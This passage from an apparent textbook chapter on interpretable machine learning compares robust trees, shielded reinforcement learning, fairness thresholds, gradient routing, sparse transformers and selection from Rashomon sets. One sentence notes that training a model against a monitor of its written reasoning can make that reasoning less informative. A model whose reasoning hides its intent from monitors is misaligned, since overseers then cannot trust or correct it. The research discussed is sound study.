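Moshkovitz and colleagues compared ordinary trees with trees from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), and the robust trees had fewer tests on 11 of 13 data sets. But in six of the 13, every feature was binary, coded as 0 or 1. Both kinds of tree split these features at 0.5, so a change of 0.05 had no effect and there was no robustness to gain. The table shows the other seven data sets. Its last two columns give the average change needed to alter a correct prediction, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

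| Data | Tests, ordinary | Tests, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 30.0 | 30.7 | 91% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 15.2 | 7.4 | 94% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 | 27.9 | 74% | 73% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Heart disease | 20.3 | 13.6 | 76% | 79% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Radar signals | 11.3 | 8.6 | 89% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
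| Mammography | 27.4 | 12.4 | 79% | 79% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Spam | 153.9 | 72.3 | 92% | 87% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The robust trees were smaller on six of these seven data sets, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. But they were also smaller on five of the six where robustness made no difference. On COMPAS, for example, the average fell from 67.8 tests to 33.7. Some of the reduction must therefore come from other differences between the two learners, or from their separately chosen depth limits.

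A stricter requirement may also call for deeper trees. The 2019 paper that introduced the robust learner tested it on breast-cancer data with a permitted change of 0.3 instead of 0.05. Each model combined up to ten trees, with a depth of 8 for the robust trees and 6 for the ordinary ones.

Sometimes robust training is unnecessary. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), ordinary trees were as accurate under attack as trees trained for robustness on two data sets, one about blood donors and one about survival after cancer surgery. In such cases a designer could pick a robust tree from a Rashomon set of good ordinary trees.

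## Building constraints in, adding them later, or selecting for them

Designers can meet a requirement by building it into training, adding a correction to the finished model, or picking a model that already meets it, such as a tree that happens to be robust. The few experiments that compare these options mostly measure performance, but their results also bear on how much a reader has to understand.

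### Shielding an agent during training or afterwards

A shield can restrict an agent to safe actions from the start of training. Alternatively, designers can train the agent without a shield, then add one to correct the finished policy when it picks an unsafe action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two arrangements on five problems, including a bouncing ball, a cruise controller and an oil pump.

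They computed each shield from a grid and simulations, as in the later tool Uppaal Coshy. This sampling doesn't prove that a shield is safe, but with enough sampled points in each cell, they found no unsafe runs, even when a shielded agent acted at random.

Other agents trained without a shield and received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. Larger penalties made these agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Those with small penalties had the lowest costs of all the agents but broke the safety requirement. Agents shielded during training performed better than those shielded only afterwards.

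The paper gives exact figures for the cruise controller, which is scored by adding up the gap to the car in front over 120 seconds; a lower total is better. When a shield blocks an action, several safe actions may remain, so a shield added after training also needs a rule for choosing a replacement, and the researchers tried four.

| When the shield applies, and how it picks a replacement | Cost | Interventions |
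|---|---|---|
| After training, at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, to keep interventions low | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, to keep the cost low | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Compared with random replacement, the best replacement rule lowered the cost by 5 per cent, while shielding during training lowered it by 39 per cent. With shielding during training, the car followed at an average of about 58 metres instead of 95. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a policy that depends on unsafe actions. Once the shield blocks those actions, the rest of the policy may no longer work well.

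Shielding during training also seems to give a more readable policy than adding the shield afterwards. For the bouncing ball, adding the shield afterwards kept the old policy and added regions where the shield forces a hit. The researchers describe the policy trained with a shield as "significantly simpler", because the agent never explores unsafe states. They base this on diagrams of the two policies and don't report the size of either one.

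### Why frequent interventions make behaviour hard to predict

Suppose a person can predict the cruise policy's choice in every state. If the car chooses an action once a second, as in the 2019 version of the model, 13.5 interventions in 120 seconds affect about 11 per cent of its actions. Someone who knows only the policy will predict those actions wrongly.

Predicting a whole stretch of driving is harder. If interventions were independent of each other, the chance of ten seconds without one would be

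(1 − 13.5/120)¹⁰ ≈ 0.30.

An intervention puts the car in a position the person did not expect, so the rest of the predicted route is wrong too. Interventions probably cluster when the cars are close together. Stretches without interventions would then be more common than this calculation suggests, but the wrong predictions would come at the most dangerous moments.

Knowing both the policy and the shield may not be enough to understand the car's behaviour. With random replacement, nobody can predict which safe action the car will take when several remain. The rules that minimise interventions or cost come from further optimisation, so they add another learned component to understand. The rule that minimised cost also led to 29 per cent more interventions than random replacement, which made the policy a worse guide to what the car would do.

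When the shield is present during training, the policy learns to choose among the allowed actions, so the car does what the policy chooses. A reader doesn't need the shield to predict what the car will do, but may still want to see it to learn why the policy avoids certain actions.

### Fairness constraints or separate thresholds

Adding a fairness requirement after training can work as well as building it in. Many classifiers produce a score and give a favourable decision when it is above a threshold. A common adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

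Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this adjustment with methods that constrain training or alter the training data. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because the methods started from models of different quality and allowed different amounts of unfairness.

Cruz and Hardt correct for the first flaw by choosing the group thresholds that give each trained model, including the constrained ones, its highest accuracy, whatever the effect on fairness. This shows how good each model's scores are without the constraint. They then correct for the second flaw by taking the model with the most accurate scores and calculating its best thresholds for each permitted level of unfairness.

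They trained about 11,000 models with 20 combinations of methods. The main tests used US census data to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health coverage, and compared error rates between four racial groups. In every test, setting a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error. One method that constrains training took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

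The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. In two cases the method altered the training data, and in the third it constrained training. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) nevertheless argues that constraints in training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the learner optimises both together. This is a general argument. Cruz and Hardt tested the question directly, but only on tabular data, not images or text.

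The results are also less certain for readable models. On all five census tasks, the most accurate model was a boosted one. In theory, using a separate threshold for each group is close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible, but a small tree's scores may not be. A tree with eight leaves gives at most eight different scores, so each group has at most nine thresholds that produce different decisions. With so few choices, there may be no pair of thresholds that brings the error rates close together.

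### One model, or a model and a correction

With separate thresholds, the reader has to understand a correction as well as the model. The correction is one number for each group, and its purpose is clear. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes how separate thresholds would work in a child-welfare system that assesses whether children can safely return to their families. The amount of evidence needed to raise the assessed risk would depend on the family's protected group.

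A constraint in training can leave a single model instead, but its purpose may be hidden, as in the FairCORELS rule about working hours.

Designers can also write separate thresholds into a small tree. Suppose a tree flags anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent, and the adjustment lowers the threshold to 40 per cent for one group. If only one leaf has a risk between 40 and 50 per cent, the designer only needs to add a test for group membership at that leaf. This adds two nodes, but the tree now treats otherwise identical people differently, which may be illegal.

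Requiring exactly equal error rates across groups can force a system to make some decisions at random, and no reader can predict those. Suppose a lender's score works better for men than for women. One threshold for men approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't. For women, a threshold that also approves 20 per cent of those who wouldn't repay approves at most 70 per cent of those who would.

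To give men the same rates as women, the lender could pick one man in six at random, ignore his score and approve him with a probability of 20 per cent. The approval rate among men who would repay then falls to

5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%,

while the rate among those who wouldn't stays at 20 per cent. The groups now have equal error rates, but two men with identical applications may get different answers. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions. In this case, a slightly weaker constraint makes the system much easier to simulate.

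### Giving a capability a known place in a network

Thresholds correct a network's output without making the network itself more readable. Some researchers instead use training to control where a capability develops. Normally, each training example can change every weight in a network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply these changes by a mask that the designer chooses:

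change in *w* = −η × *m*(*x*, *w*) × ∂L/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *x* is the training example, L is the loss and η sets the size of each step. The mask *m* is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 otherwise. A designer might let texts about dangerous viruses change only a reserved block of units, then delete the block after training. In experiments, such a block could also absorb related knowledge from unlabelled texts. This routing can make the network somewhat worse at its other tasks.

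Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a later version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In one test, they removed knowledge of biology from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many further training steps as it did after using a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Here too, building the requirement in worked better than adding it later, though the model learned other subjects slightly less efficiently. Both versions show a reader where to look for a capability, but not how the units there produce it.

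In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They then searched for the circuits that perform simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

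The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. Because the constraint was aimed directly at making the models easier to read, the experiment doesn't show how a safety constraint would affect circuit size.

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by training the model against a monitor of that reasoning.

### The set of models that are already good

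With selection, the designer looks for a model that meets the requirement among models that a learner finds without it. This starts from a Rashomon set, which Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define for small trees as follows. Each tree *t* has a score, where lower is better:

score(*t*) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

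If *t** is the tree with the lowest score, the Rashomon set with margin ε is

R(ε) = { *t* : score(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × score(*t**) }.

For example, let λ be 0.01 and suppose the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 15 per cent of cases, giving a score of 0.20. With a margin of 2 per cent, the set contains every tree with a score up to 0.204. A six-leaf tree qualifies only if it misclassifies at most 14.4 per cent of cases, and any larger tree in the set must likewise be more accurate than the best tree. With a margin of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.22, and a seven-leaf tree could qualify with the same 15 per cent error.

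TreeFARMS, by Xin and colleagues, was the first algorithm to list the whole set for trees of this kind. It drops unpromising partial trees early, much as CORELS drops partial lists, but the sets can still be very large. For the COMPAS data, a margin of 15 per cent and a λ of 0.005 gave about 10¹² trees, so in such cases a designer has to work with a sample.

Once a computer has listed the trees in the set, it can check each one for a requirement such as monotonicity or fairness. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, point out that this helps people who can't state all their requirements in advance. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that users can choose a simpler or fairer tree without adding that preference to the learner's objective.

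Listing the set is difficult because exact algorithms need time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. PRAXIS, the method by Heile and colleagues, is much faster because it uses quickly built trees to estimate which tests are worth exploring. It usually finds almost the whole set but may miss some trees. A designer can therefore use it to find a suitable tree, but can't conclude from a failed search that none exists.

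### Fair and robust trees without special training

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (Hsu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether selection can replace specialised training methods. The researchers listed the Rashomon sets of small trees for data sets about high-stakes decisions and scored the trees on seven measures of qualities such as fairness, robustness, stability and privacy. The sets almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the leading method designed for that quality.

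For these data, a designer could often obtain a fair or robust model no larger than other good small trees. However, the study examined each quality separately, so the fairest tree and the most robust one may be different. It is harder to determine whether one tree can meet several requirements at once.

Choosing from a huge set also makes it easy to mistake luck for fairness. If a designer picks the tree with the smallest gap between groups from a million trees, that gap may be small partly because of chance in the training data. It may be much larger on new cases, as it was in Kanamori's experiments with German credit data. Checking the chosen tree on data not used to choose it would reveal this.

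### What many released trees reveal

An organisation might want to publish the whole set to show that it had considered alternatives. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, first released in November 2025, found that this can expose the training data. They prove that the information a single tree contains about its training data grows at most in proportion to

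number of leaves × log(number of features).

One small tree therefore reveals little. But different trees divide the same people in different ways, and an attacker can combine the results.

In one experiment, researchers built Rashomon sets from 100 training cases and gave up to 200 trees, one after another, to an attack program that tried to reconstruct the cases. The program reconstructed them more accurately as it received more trees. It was also more accurate when the researchers chose trees whose predictions differed as much as possible than when they chose trees similar to the best one.

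This doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell whether a particular person was in the data. Hsu and colleagues prove that adding or removing a few cases barely changes the set when the data set is large, so the set reveals little about whether any one person was included. The set mainly leaks information about the data as a whole.

The same variety is useful because an attack that fools one tree may not fool another. In the paper's tests, the trees that resisted attacks on the best tree tended to be those whose predictions differed most from its predictions. An organisation could respond to an attack by switching to one of these trees without retraining, though users would have to learn the new tree after each switch. These trees are "robust" in a narrower sense than adversarially trained models, because they survived attacks designed for a different tree and might fail against attacks designed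 for them.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set of models inside the organisation and publishing only a few representative ones. This protects the training data, but outsiders can't check whether a safer or simpler alternative was available.

### When the set is too small

Selection works only if the set contains a model that meets the requirement. Let V be the best score of any tree and V_C the best score of any tree that satisfies the constraint C. The Rashomon set contains a suitable tree exactly when

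V_C ≤ (1 + ε) × V.

If any of the candidate trees meet the constraint, choosing the one with the best score among them gives the same result as building the constraint into a perfect search. If none do, the designer must accept a larger margin, change the model class or use another method.

The imaginary pneumonia patients from the first section show how selection can fail. With a penalty of 4 per leaf, the best tree had a total of 12, and the best tree that obeyed the constraint had 16. If the designer considered only trees within 2 per cent of the best total, or even 30 per cent, all of them would have the asthma error. The margin would have to be at least a third to include a tree without it.

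The models in a set can also disagree on only a limited share of cases. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, use a bound from earlier work. If the best model is wrong on a share L of cases and another is wrong on at most L + ε, where ε is now an added share of errors, the two can disagree on at most 2L + ε. This is because, with two possible answers, they disagree only where exactly one is wrong.

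There is plenty of room for selection when the best model makes many errors. If its error rate is 25 per cent, another equally accurate model could disagree with it on up to half of all cases. But if the best model's error rate (L) and the extra error allowed (ε) are both 1 per cent, the models disagree on at most 3 per cent. Suppose the best model approves men 10 percentage points more often than women, and the groups are equally large. Closing that gap means changing at least 5 per cent of all decisions, which is more than the 3 per cent limit, so no model in the set can close it.

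A limit on model size narrows the choice further. Langlade and colleagues measured this for scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's features. They used a solver to find the largest gaps in statistical parity, in either direction, that a good model could have. A model counted as good if its error was within a set margin of the best model's. They set the margin as a percentage of the difference between the best model's error and the error of always predicting the more common outcome. If these errors are 15 and 25 per cent, a 20 per cent margin allows an error of up to 17 per cent.

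The table shows the results for the Default credit data. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means that the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Margin | Gaps with at most 15 non-zero coefficients | Gaps with at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to 5.9 | no such model |
| 5% | −18.5 to 7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to 12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to 13.7 | −17.6 to 5.3 |

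With 15 coefficients, a designer could choose a model that favours either group. With nine, the average range lies entirely below zero at margins of 5 and 10 per cent, and no model is available at 1 per cent. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a scoring system with at most nine coefficients and a 10 per cent margin will inevitably disadvantage women. This is less certain than they suggest, because the upper end of the range at that margin, −0.9, is an average over five samples of 500 people, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. In some samples it was probably above zero.

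Changing the model class can help more than changing the margin. Decision diagrams resemble trees but allow branches to rejoin. On the same data, with only four tests and a margin of 1 per cent, their average gaps ranged from −27.2 to 18.1 points. However, those tests are harder to read because each combines several features, as in an oblique tree.

There is less research on selecting policies. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found policies that behaved identically in a model of their environment but differed in their internal structure. A designer could choose the most readable of these without losing performance in that model. But the policies could behave differently when conditions changed, so a safety check in the original environment doesn't show that they are all equally safe elsewhere.

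When an ordinary Rashomon set contains no suitable model, a designer can build in the requirement that must always hold and select for the rest. Babbar and colleagues do this with falling trees.
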